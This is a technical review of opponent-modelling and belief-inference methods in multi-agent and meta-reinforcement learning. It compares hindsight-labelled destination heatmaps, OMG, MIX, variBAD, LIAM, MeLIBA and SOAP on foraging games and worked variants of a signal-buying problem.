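Two agents move around an 11-by-11 grid for at most 50 steps. A piece of food gives 1 point to the agent that reaches it first, or half a point to each if both arrive together. The agents see only cells within a radius of 2 or 5, depending on the experiment, and can't see through walls. The dense map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, and the sparse map has seven spread out behind walls. Food and agents start in the same places every time, so an agent can learn the layout and is mainly uncertain about what its opponent is doing.

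Both maps are symmetric, so two perfect players would each get half the food on average. This share, the game value, is 2.5 pieces on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one. An agent can exceed it against an opponent that makes mistakes.

The learning agent trained against Greedy, a hand-written opponent that heads for the nearest food it believes is left but gives up on it if it believes the learner is closer. The learner played two other opponents, Simple and the tracker, only in testing. Simple picks a piece of food at random and sticks with it until it is gone. The tracker sees the whole map. Of the food it can reach before the learner, it goes to the piece nearest the learner and waits there.

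### Labels from hindsight

Predicting another agent's destination should be easier than predicting its moves, because many sequences of moves can lead to the same place. Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, point out that six sequences of four moves lead from a cell to the one two rows up and two columns across. A destination also stays fixed for several steps, much like an option, but the agent has to infer the destination another agent has committed to instead of keeping to an option of its own.

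Petran and Edelkamp's model is a transformer that takes the current observation and up to 50 earlier ones. It also receives the change from each observation to the next, which helps it detect that the opponent has just moved out of view. It outputs a heatmap that gives, for each of the 121 cells, the probability that the opponent is going there.

The labels come from looking back over each finished episode. Suppose the opponent took food at steps 8 and 20 and none after that. The label for steps 1 to 8 is the cell of the first piece, and for steps 9 to 20 it is the cell of the second. For the remaining steps, it is the cell where the opponent ended up. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method that, as described in *GCHR* (2025), relabels an agent's failed attempts with goals it happened to reach. Petran and Edelkamp relabel the opponent's behaviour instead of the agent's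 own. This requires the true state of the game, including moves the agent never saw, so the labels are privileged training information.

They then blur each label. If $d(c)$ is the distance from cell $c$ to the true destination, the target $G$ and the loss for the predicted heatmap $\hat G$ are

$$G(c)\propto e^{-d(c)^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}\big(G\,\|\,\hat G\big)$$

The blur makes the loss smaller for a near miss than for a distant one. The variance $\sigma^2$ shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5 during training, so away from the edges of the map the target puts about 8% of its probability on the true cell at first and 32% at the end. Even a heatmap that matches the target perfectly therefore spreads probability over several cells, so one can't read its values as the agent's actual degree of belief in each cell.

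Hindsight labels also record which food the opponent eventually took, which may not be the food it was heading for at the time. If Greedy walks towards one piece for six steps, gives up because the learner is closer, and later takes another piece, all six steps get the second piece as their label. The model therefore learns which food the opponent is likely to get next, given how the learner usually plays. This is arguably more useful than knowing the opponent's current target, but the predictions could be wrong if the learner started playing differently.

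### From heatmap to action

The agent chooses its moves with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return $Q$ from each possible action. Petran and Edelkamp add the heatmap to the network's input as an extra map layer, alongside those for walls, food and the agent's own position. They were concerned that a short vector like LIAM's would have too little influence next to the network's much larger map features.

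A Q-network learns partly from its own estimates. In one-step learning, the target for an action is essentially

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o_{t+1},a',\hat G_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.985. If the nearest food is 12 steps away, the estimate at the starting cell can't reflect it until at least 12 successive updates have carried the value back. Three-step learning adds up three real rewards before using an estimate, which cuts this to four. One-step learning is therefore slower and more exposed to errors in the estimates when rewards are rare.

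The table gives the share of the game value that each agent earned against Greedy, averaged over three seeds.

| Map | Vision radius | Learning | Plain DQN | DQN with opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 2 | One-step | about 60% | 82% |
| Sparse | 5 | One-step | 48% | 91% |
| Sparse | 2 | Three-step | 77% | 95% |
| Sparse | 5 | Three-step | 88% | 100% |
| Dense | 2 | One-step | 55% | 82% |
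| Dense | 5 | One-step | 96% | 105% |
| Dense | 2 | Three-step | 91% | 100% |
| Dense | 5 | Three-step | 100% | 102% |

Plain DQN had degenerate seeds in three of the four one-step configurations. On the sparse map with a radius of 2, one of its three seeds collapsed completely, and the 60% figure excludes that seed. All three seeds did badly on the sparse map with a radius of 5 and on the dense map with a radius of 2. The agent with the opponent model had no collapsed seeds in any configuration.

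So the opponent model made training more reliable, but so did the much simpler change of switching plain DQN from one-step to three-step learning. On the sparse map with a radius of 5, that switch raised its result from 48% to 88%, nearly as high as the one-step agent with the opponent model. Plain one-step DQN also did worse on this map when it could see further, which is odd if hidden information was the problem. Its failure there seems to come more from the learning algorithm than from what it couldn't see.

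A belief map had a similar effect. This extra input estimates where the food and the opponent are and updates with each sighting. The results above are from runs without it. When Petran and Edelkamp gave it to both agents on the sparse map, the average lead of the agent with the opponent model fell from 0.96 pieces of food to 0.04 with a radius of 5, partly because that agent got worse. With a radius of 2, the lead fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. If the agent sees the opponent fairly often, knowing where it probably is can apparently replace knowing where it is going.

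### Unfamiliar opponents and plentiful food

In the three-step runs on the sparse map, the learner kept its lead against Simple, an opponent it had never played, by 0.31 pieces of food with a radius of 2 and 0.52 with a radius of 5. The first figure is weak evidence by itself, because its standard deviation across three seeds is also 0.31. The opponent model, however, had trained on recorded games that included Simple. The test therefore shows that the Q-network could use the heatmap against an opponent it had not played, but not whether the heatmap would help against a kind of forager that the opponent model had never encountered.

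Against the tracker, the lead in the three-step runs almost vanished, at 0.12 and 0.02. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that a forager's destination is information the learner lacks, whereas the tracker's destination depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. This is sensible, but neither the opponent model nor the Q-network had trained on a tracker, so poor transfer would produce much the same result. Training a second agent against the tracker would separate the two explanations. In either case, the tracker gives up about 2.2 pieces of food to take roughly one from the learner.

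The opponent model's lead over plain DQN was also small on the dense map. An agent that loses a race for food there has other food close by, so a wrong guess about the opponent does little harm. Wherever plain DQN reached at least 90% of the game value, the opponent model added at most 0.23 pieces of food.

### Blanking the heatmap

An opponent model could help the agent learn a better policy, or it could supply useful information during play. To separate these effects, Petran and Edelkamp set every cell of the heatmap to zero while the trained agents played. Any remaining lead over plain DQN must come from what the Q-network learned in training. The table below shows some of the results in pieces of food, and its two dense-map rows average runs with and without the belief map.

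| Setting | Opponent | Return with heatmap | Return when blanked | Lead with heatmap | Lead when blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, radius 2, three-step | Greedy | 3.33 | 2.23 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Sparse, radius 5, three-step | Greedy | 3.50 | 3.02 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Sparse, radius 5, three-step | Simple | 2.81 | 2.57 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Sparse, radius 5, one-step | Greedy | 3.17 | 2.50 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
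| Dense, radius 2, one-step | Greedy | 2.18 | 2.13 | +0.57 | +0.53 |
| Dense, radius 2, one-step | Tracker | 1.71 | 1.68 | +0.48 | +0.44 |

With three-step learning on the sparse map, where both agents trained well, blanking the heatmap removed the whole lead in five of six cases, the exception being Simple with a radius of 5. The drop against Greedy was more than twice as large with a radius of 2 as with 5, so the agent depended more on the heatmap when it saw less. In the one-step runs, a good part of the lead remained, and nearly all of it remained on the dense map with a radius of 2.

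This test has the same problem as the blanked messages in Yang and colleagues' cooking game. A real heatmap always sums to one, so the zeros were unfamiliar input, and *BASED-XAI* (2022) repeats a general warning by Hooker and colleagues about ablations of this kind. In the first row, for example, the blanked agent did much worse than plain DQN, which never had a heatmap, so the agent must have come to depend on the heatmap in a way that made it play badly without one.

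Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge this, but it affects their two conclusions differently. Unfamiliar zeros would normally make the agent play worse, so the lead that remains after blanking if anything underestimates how much the opponent model helps during training. The size of the drop probably overstates how much it helps while acting.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes the usual remedy of removing an input and then retraining. Here that would produce plain DQN again and measure both kinds of help together. A better control would replace the heatmap with one from another episode, or with one that spreads its probability evenly over the remaining food.

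For planning, the benefit during training is easier to separate from the benefit at evaluation, because switching off the planner leaves the policy's inputs unchanged and so avoids the problem with the zeros. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) studied MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and the full agent scores 100. Agents that planned during training but not in the final evaluation had a median score of 90 across eight tasks, so most of the benefit came from training. In Go on a small board, they scored only 55.5.

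### An opponent model or just a memory?

The agent with the opponent model had several advantages besides a forecast of the opponent's destination. Petran and Edelkamp first trained the transformer on recorded games between Simple and Greedy agents, with privileged labels, whereas plain DQN had no comparable head start. They added this pretraining because in early runs without it, the heatmaps were at first no better than noise, so the Q-network learned to give them almost no weight and continued to do so after they improved.

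The transformer also received 50 steps of history, while plain DQN received only the current observation and, in some runs, the belief map. The experiment had no recurrent baseline, so it can't show whether the agent needed an opponent model or would have done as well with an ordinary memory trained to maximize return. Petran and Edelkamp say that they did not separate the effect of inferring destinations from that of adding structured information about the past.

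This matters a lot for the claim about stability. A recurrent Q-network with the same 50 observations might have been just as stable, or less stable, since recurrent networks can be hard to train with one-step learning. A second useful baseline would be the same transformer, pretrained on the same games to predict the agent's own next observation. LIAM did badly when its decoder had that target, which suggests that the opponent's data would still matter.

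More narrowly, the study shows that adding a pretrained, history-based forecast to a memoryless DQN helps most where plain DQN trains badly. Where plain DQN trains well, the forecast still helps against foragers when food is scarce, but adds little when food is plentiful.

### Predicting what affects return

Petran and Edelkamp could choose a good target by hand because only food gives reward in their game. Yu and colleagues had tried to choose one automatically with a method called OMG. It uses the agent's own value estimates to pick the opponent's "subgoal" from the states in the next few steps of a recorded game. In cooperative games it picks the state that is best for the agent, and in games with conflicting interests it picks the worst. The subgoal is therefore closer to the part of the opponent's path that matters most to the agent than to anything the opponent was trying to reach.

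On a small foraging task, Yu and colleagues found that OMG scored about the same as LIAM but finished episodes in fewer steps. Choosing the subgoal at random, or always using the next state or the third one, worked less well. OMG also did better than LIAM in predator-prey and with unfamiliar teammates in StarCraft. But it assumes the agent can observe the full state and everyone's past actions, which an agent with short vision cannot do.

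Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single prediction target suits every game. In rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next move matters, while in chess the position several moves ahead may matter more. Their method, MIX, trains four recurrent encoders on the agent's own observations and actions. The first learns to predict the opponent's next action, the second the opponent's current observation, the third a state one or two steps ahead, and the fourth the agent's own return over the next few steps. As in LIAM, the prediction targets can include information available only during training, and the gradient of the return objective doesn't reach the encoders.

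A small gating network then combines the four. If $e^k$ is the output of encoder $k$ after rescaling, the policy receives

$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k\odot e^k$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number, and the weights for each number add up to one across the encoders. The gate trains together with the policy for return, so it can learn to favour the predictions that help and suppress the rest.

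The fourth encoder is the new one. Let $R_t$ be the agent's return over the next $H$ steps, with $H$ between 2 and 10 depending on the game, and let $f(z_t,R)$ be a learned score for how well a return $R$ fits the encoder's output $z_t$. The encoder minimises a contrastive loss called InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(z_t,R_t)}}{\sum_j e^{f(z_t,R_j)}}\right]$$

The sum runs over the returns in a batch of training data, so the encoder has to pick out the return that actually followed. With four candidates, a uniform guess gives a loss of 1.39, and putting 70% probability on the right one gives 0.36. Minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between $z_t$ and the return, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues prove that more mutual information about future rewards lowers an upper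 bound on the agent's uncertainty about its total return.

However, an agent can become more certain of its return without learning which action to take. In the signal problem, an agent with a lead of two signals for left expects to earn 0.88 at the exit, and so does an agent with a lead of two for right, because each leaves by the exit it favours. An encoder that predicts only return could give both agents the same vector, and the policy would then have no information about which exit to take. MIX's other encoders can supply that information.

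### What mattered in which game

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with LIAM, MeLIBA, OMG and a PPO agent that had neither a memory nor an opponent model. They used four games. In Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, the agent plays at least 33 hands in a row against one opponent. The others were predator-prey with limited vision, level-based foraging with full vision, and a football attack against six computer-controlled opponents.

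MIX was best or close to best in all four. LIAM did about as well in poker, where a hand lasts only two or three steps, and OMG matched MIX in foraging when the opponents were fairly similar. In predator-prey with similar opponents, OMG did worse than the agent with no opponent model. The gaps between methods generally grew as the opponents became more varied.

The tests of single encoders say more about what is worth predicting. Each used one encoder's output without the gate:

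| Encoder's target | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's next action | Football | Most other games |
| Opponent's observation | Poker, slightly ahead of MIX | At least one other game |
| Future state | Poker | At least one other game |
| Agent's own return | Predator-prey and foraging | Poker |

Predicting the opponent's observation helps in poker because it includes the opponent's card, which decides who wins if nobody folds. The opponent's next action was a poor target in most of the games, even though MeLIBA predicts it and LIAM includes it among its targets. An encoder can use its capacity to predict differences in the opponent's behaviour that hardly change what the agent should do. This fits the dense foraging map, where the opponent's destination mattered little because there was other food nearby.

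It isn't a direct test of irrelevance, because the four targets also differ in how hard they are to learn and how far into the future they extend. A more direct test could give the opponents a habit that never affects the agent's return, such as sending meaningless messages, and measure how much each method's performance drops. I expect LIAM's performance to drop more than the return encoder's, but nobody has run this experiment here.

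MIX did better in foraging, football and predator-prey than a single recurrent encoder with as many parameters as MIX's four encoders combined, trained on all four targets at once. It also did better than the plain PPO network with the four prediction losses added. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues think that the losses interfere with each other when they share a network, much as inference losses interfered with training for return in Beck and colleagues' gridworld. Joining the four encoders' outputs without a gate did worse than MIX in foraging, so the filtering seems to help too.

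They also trained a linear probe to identify the opponent from the return encoder's output. It did clearly better than the same probe on an untrained encoder, a stricter baseline that the Overcooked study lacked. Training an encoder to predict the agent's own return therefore does make its output carry some information about who the opponent is. But in football every opponent follows the same built-in program, so MIX's gain there can't come from telling opponents apart. It more likely comes from better forecasts of the next few moments of play.

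None of the comparisons included a recurrent policy trained only for return. The single-encoder control has a memory, but it is trained only on prediction losses, so it isn't a substitute for RL². MIX also takes 5.2 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 1.8 for plain PPO, and 4.3 hours to train, compared with 3.2. Its training time is far below MeLIBA's 25.6 hours, but a recurrent policy might have achieved some of the same gain without any of the four prediction targets.

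## The methods compared on one problem

Nobody has tested variBAD, LIAM, MeLIBA, SOAP and a recurrent policy on the signal problem, so the beliefs and returns given for it below are predictions based on the methods' designs. Measured results appear with the names of the researchers who obtained them.

| Method | What the latent stands for | Can it change within an episode? | What trains it | Extra data in training | What the policy receives |
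|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| variBAD | The task's reward and transition rules | No, only the estimate of it changes | ELBO for rewards and states over the whole run | None | Means and variances |
| LIAM | The other agent's situation and behaviour | Yes | Error in reproducing the other agent's current observation and action | The other agent's observations and actions | A point estimate, which can encode probabilities |
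| MeLIBA | The other agent's character and mental state | Only the mental state | ELBO for the other agent's later actions | None, but the agent must always see the others' actions | Means and variances |
| SOAP | The agent's own current plan | Yes | Return | None | An option, weighted by its probability |
| Recurrent policy | Nothing specified in advance | Yes | Return | None | A memory vector with no separate measure of uncertainty |

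### Two numbers or one sample

In the signal problem, the agent should buy signals until one exit is two ahead and then leave. Suppose variBAD's latent variable $m$ is a single number, and the decoder predicts mostly left signals when $m$ is positive and mostly right signals when it is negative. When the signals are level, the encoder could output a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which puts half the probability on each side of zero. When left is two ahead, a mean of 0.78 and a variance of 0.25 would put 94% of the probability above zero, matching the correct belief. A trained encoder might well output other numbers, especially since scoring it on future signals can make it overconfident. The policy can still learn the right rule as long as the numbers differ between the two leads.

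One sample from the same distributions doesn't separate them. A value of 0.5 is only about twice as likely at a lead of two as when the signals are level, and the policy has to respond to it the same way in both cases. This is why Zintgraf and colleagues argue that LIOM, whose policy receives a sample, can't learn to be Bayes-optimal.

Suppose a policy's only input is a new sample before each decision, and the sample only names an exit. The policy could leave by that exit with a fixed probability and otherwise buy a signal. The best probability is about 18%, which earns roughly 0.35, less than half of the optimal 0.735. If the policy also receives the latest signal, it can recover part of the difference, since following one signal earns 0.55.

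LIAM needs another agent to model, such as a guide who knows the good exit and sends the signals. Its decoder would learn to predict what the guide knows, giving left a probability of 0.5 after equal numbers of left and right signals and 0.941 after two more left signals than right. LIAM's vector is only a point estimate, but the policy loses nothing here because the quantity estimated is itself a probability. MeLIBA could treat the guide as having one of two characters, which mostly signal left or mostly signal right. It would then work much like variBAD, and its changing latent would add little.

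### Counting SOAP's options

SOAP would need five options if the option alone had to determine the action. Three would buy a signal, at leads of −1, 0 and +1 (counting left as positive), and two would leave by the left and right exits. The three buying options have to stay separate because the right response to the next signal depends on the lead. After a signal for left, for example, an agent at +1 should leave, an agent at 0 moves to +1 and should buy again, and an agent at −1 returns to 0 and should also buy again.

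Three options are enough for SOAP on this problem, and Ishida and Henriques used four in all their experiments. Storing the current lead would take five, but SOAP's sub-policies also receive the latest observation, so an option only has to store the lead before the latest signal. The sub-policy can then leave when that signal brings the lead to two. SOAP starts each episode with all options equally likely, which does no harm if every option responds to the initial lack of a signal by buying one and switching to "level".

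Probabilities over fewer options would be a poor substitute. SOAP's chance of taking an action is an average over its options, weighted by their probabilities, so it changes in proportion to those probabilities. To never leave at 0.80 and always leave at 0.941, an agent needs a sharp threshold, which VariBAD's policy network can learn but an average of two sub-policies can't produce.

Another problem with PPOEM is that it assigns options in hindsight. Suppose the agent left at a lead of two in every episode of a batch, and it has two rough options, "head left" and "head right", that seldom switch. If an episode ended at the left exit, the backward pass assigns "head left" to every step, including the one before the first signal. The agent had no evidence then about which exit was good, but the label matches the good exit 94.1% of the time. An agent that had the label at that step could leave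 immediately and earn 0.882 on average.

Anything that learns from these labels, such as PPOEM's option values, can rely on information the agent won't have when it acts. SOAP gives both options a probability of 0.5 at that step because it uses only the past. The leak would disappear if the options tracked the lead exactly, since the signals so far would then determine the option and hindsight would add no information. It is therefore mainly a problem while the agent is still learning what its options should store.

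A recurrent policy only needs to learn the same three-way count. The closest problem with measured results is the tiger problem, where Kuo and colleagues found that a recurrent policy came close to the optimum when the tiger did not move, with or without a prediction loss. I expect that all five designs can represent the best rule for the basic signal problem, and that the differences between them come from how easily they learn it.

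### The paying exit switches

Suppose now that the exits swap places with probability 0.1 before each new signal, and that they stay locked until the agent has received six signals. The agent receives four signals for left and then two for right. If the good exit never changed, the belief in left would be 0.941. The correct belief is 0.27, because a swap explains the last two signals well. An agent that ignores possible swaps leaves by the left exit expecting 0.882, but loses 0.455 on average.

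This variation hurts variBAD most, because its decoder has to account for the whole run with one value of $m$. Suppose the exits swap after the fifth of ten signals. A decoder that assumes left is good throughout gets an expected log-probability of −9.2, while one that gives left and right equal chances gets −6.9. Training therefore favours averaging the two halves over describing either one correctly.

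Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, using a simulated ant that had to run in a target direction that changed abruptly several times per episode. They kept the average time between changes the same and lengthened the episodes from 100 steps to as many as 500, so that each contained more changes. VariBAD's reward per step fell as the number of changes grew. In an example episode, its latent mean drifted smoothly and gave little sign of when the direction had changed.

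The paper's own method, SeCBAD, also estimates how long the current conditions have lasted. For each possible length $g$, an encoder forms a belief from the last $g$ steps alone. At every step, the current stretch of constant conditions either continues or ends and a new one begins, and SeCBAD raises the probability of the lengths whose beliefs predicted the latest reward and state well. The decoder reconstructs only the current stretch. With SeCBAD, the number of switches had little effect on reward per step.

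*DynaMITE-RL* (2024) similarly found that reconstructing the full sequence made training less efficient when the hidden context changed, and limited reconstruction to the current session.

Chen and colleagues also tested a recurrent PPO policy and a baseline that allows the latent to change at every step. Both did fairly well when a single step was enough to reveal the target, as in the cheetah tasks with changing direction or speed, but SeCBAD was clearly better when the agent had to combine evidence from several steps. If conditions usually last a while, building this into the model helps the agent decide which evidence to keep, so a latent that can change at any time isn't always the best choice.

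SeCBAD had an advantage, though, because its training used noisy readings of the hidden context from the simulator. On a bandwidth-control task for video calls, where network conditions keep changing, variBAD did better than the recurrent policy. VariBAD's wrong assumption about time clearly hurts its performance, but it can still beat a recurrent policy that doesn't make this assumption, at least if that policy hasn't been specially tuned.

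LIAM should handle the swaps better than variBAD because its decoder predicts only the guide's current observation and action. MeLIBA can also represent a swap, since it has a changing latent and a recurrent decoder, but its penalty still discourages sudden revisions. With only a few options, SOAP can approximate the possible beliefs but can't store them all. Later signals now count for more, so after one signal for left and then one for right, the belief favours right at 0.58 instead of returning to 0.5.

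A recurrent policy can represent them but may not learn them. Kuo and colleagues' moving tiger changes doors with probability 0.9 at each step, which is just as predictable as staying put with probability 0.9. In this version, when hearing was unreliable, only the agent with a prediction loss came close to the optimum.

### The hidden fact is a partner's preference

Suppose instead that a partner has a favourite exit and uses it 60% of the time. The agent gets a reward of 5 if it takes the exit its partner doesn't, and −5 if they take the same one. Before leaving, it can glimpse the partner for a reward of −0.05. The glimpse points to the favourite exit with probability 0.8.

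The payoffs are chosen so that an ideal agent should behave as before. If it assigns probability $b$ to left being the favourite, leaving by the right exit earns $2b-1$ on average, just as leaving by the favoured exit did before. The best rule is still to wait for a lead of two, and it still earns 0.735. But the payoffs are now much noisier, so after one glimpse, measuring the link between the glimpse and the payoff to the same relative precision takes about 38 times as many episodes as in the original problem.

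This hurts the recurrent policy and SOAP, because they learn from payoffs alone, and it hurts variBAD if its decoder predicts only rewards. If the decoder also predicts the glimpses, it can learn that they tend to agree, however noisy the payoffs are. MeLIBA learns directly from the partner's actions, provided the agent can see them clearly, and LIAM can learn from recorded actions. If the partner's behaviour before it leaves gives no evidence of its preference, none of these methods can infer that preference in time.

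The example isolates the explanation that Zintgraf and colleagues gave for RL²'s weak result in Treasure Hunt, where a partner's favourite colour only loosely affected the reward. It also shows that explicit inference removes only part of the difficulty, because the policy still has to use the same noisy payoffs to learn which exit to take at each belief.

The size of the payoffs also matters. If they were +1 and −1 instead of +5 and −5, the agent's best policy would be to take one glimpse, which would earn it 0.07. When a hidden fact is only loosely linked to reward, the agent often gains little by knowing it, so failing to infer it does little harm.

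### A predictable but irrelevant display

This variant adds a screen to the original signal problem. At the start of each episode, one of 1,024 pictures is chosen at random. The screen shows that picture at every second step and is blank at the others. The picture is unrelated to the exits.

If variBAD's decoder predicts observations, a latent variable that identifies the picture raises the log-probability of each appearance by 6.93 nats. One that identifies the good exit raises the log-probability of each signal by only 0.19 nats, so training puts about 36 times as much weight on the picture. The example needs the blank steps because variBAD's decoder receives the current state and could copy a picture that stayed on the screen.

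A latent with enough room can hold both facts, so the display wouldn't necessarily stop variBAD from learning the best rule. It could slow training, or crowd out information about the exit if the latent is small. Experiments on control from camera images suggest that this is a real risk. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out that methods which reconstruct every pixel aren't rewarded for discarding distractors, and *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) found that reconstruction could make training diverge so badly that the agent learned nothing.

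Replacing reconstruction with a contrastive loss may not help. *ContraBAR* (2023) learns beliefs for unknown tasks by training the agent to tell observations apart instead of reproducing them. But a picture shared by only one episode in 1,024 makes observations easy to tell apart. According to *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, contrastive methods that predict forward keep whatever is predictable over time, which includes the picture.

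A variBAD that predicts only rewards would ignore the display. MeLIBA would also ignore it, unless the guide reacted to it. If the guide can see the screen, LIAM's decoder has to reproduce the picture, because it is part of the guide's observation. Training only for return looks better here than in the other variations, because the recurrent policy and SOAP have no loss that trains them to store the picture, although they still have to learn from return that it doesn't matter.

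### Arguments for explicit inference

The most common argument for a prediction loss is that it gives the agent more to learn from. In the original signal problem it adds little at the exit, since the agent can already tell from a payoff of +1 or −1 which exit was good. It adds much more when only one of ten exits is good. An agent that leaves at random then gets 0.33 nats of information from its payoff on average, while a recorded label that names the good exit gives 2.30. This may be why RL² struggled on Kuo and colleagues' oracle bandit, where the good arm could be any of ten.

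However, an encoder can't learn from signals that the policy never buys. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, much like the one variBAD faces when rewards are rare. In the signal problem, an untrained policy that picks each of its three actions equally often buys two or more signals in one episode out of nine. The encoder gets some training data, but the policy may meanwhile learn to stop buying signals it can't yet use. VariBAD's store of old runs would help, because the encoder could keep learning from earlier signals after the policy stopped buying them.

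A second argument is that the policy can use a measure of uncertainty. This is a strong argument against giving the policy a single sample, but a weaker one against recurrent policies, which can store the lead without representing any probabilities.

An explicit belief has a clearer advantage when the problem changes after training. If the price of a signal falls below about 0.046, waiting for a lead of three becomes better. VariBAD's encoder may already distinguish a lead of two from a lead of three if both occurred in training, so only the policy would have to change. A recurrent policy that stored only what the original problem required would have no memory state for a lead of two, because it always left at that point. Kuo and colleagues' agent with a prediction loss adapted better to changed tasks, which supports this argument, though they changed the reliability of the evidence and the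 set of good arms, not the price.

An explicit belief is also easier for people to read. They can use variBAD's decoder to see the predicted payoff at each exit, and LIAM's to see what the guide probably knows. In variBAD, this is more informative than probing a recurrent network would be, because the policy gets all its information about earlier signals from the encoder's output.

The encoder's estimate can still be overconfident. A policy can learn to compensate for that, but a person who took the estimate at face value would be misled. Anyone who wants to read the encoder's beliefs for oversight should therefore check whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

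### Arguments against explicit inference

The screen example shows the drawback of a loss that differs from return. One remedy is to use return to determine what is worth inferring. Beck and colleagues note that a task description may contain too little information or too much, and if it contains too much, the policy must separate the useful facts from the rest. Their stronger baselines therefore begin by training a policy on the description to learn which facts matter. In the signal problem with a screen, this policy would receive both the identity of the good exit and the picture, and could learn to ignore the picture. Beck and colleagues found significant benefits from devoting less than 5% of training to this stage. But this stage requires a task description, and their recurrent hypernetwork did well without one.

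A latent of the wrong form can do harm even if every prediction target is relevant, as happens with variBAD when the exits swap. The shape of the distribution matters too. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* argues that the fixed Gaussian prior in methods such as PEARL can blur the boundaries between tasks, so that the agent needs more interaction to identify one. In the signal problem, a Gaussian over one number can represent any belief about two exits, because only the share of probability on each side of zero matters. With ten unrelated exits, a Gaussian over a few numbers would have more trouble representing a belief split between the second and the ninth. More flexible latents reduce the problem, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the added flexibility loses some of the benefit of a correct assumption.

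Extra data can fix the first of these faults. Soufi Enayati and colleagues explain that an inference network that gets no gradient from the policy needs another loss, based on either privileged labels or reconstruction of the agent's experience. A label for the good exit contains no picture, so training an encoder to predict the label doesn't reward it for storing one. A simulator can supply the label without extra work because it already uses that information to compute the reward.

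Labels for the partner's preference are harder to get if the partner is a person, who may not have a fixed favourite. Papoudakis and colleagues avoid such labels by training a model to reproduce the partner's observations and actions, but this brings back the risk of learning irrelevant detail, such as a screen the partner happened to be looking at.
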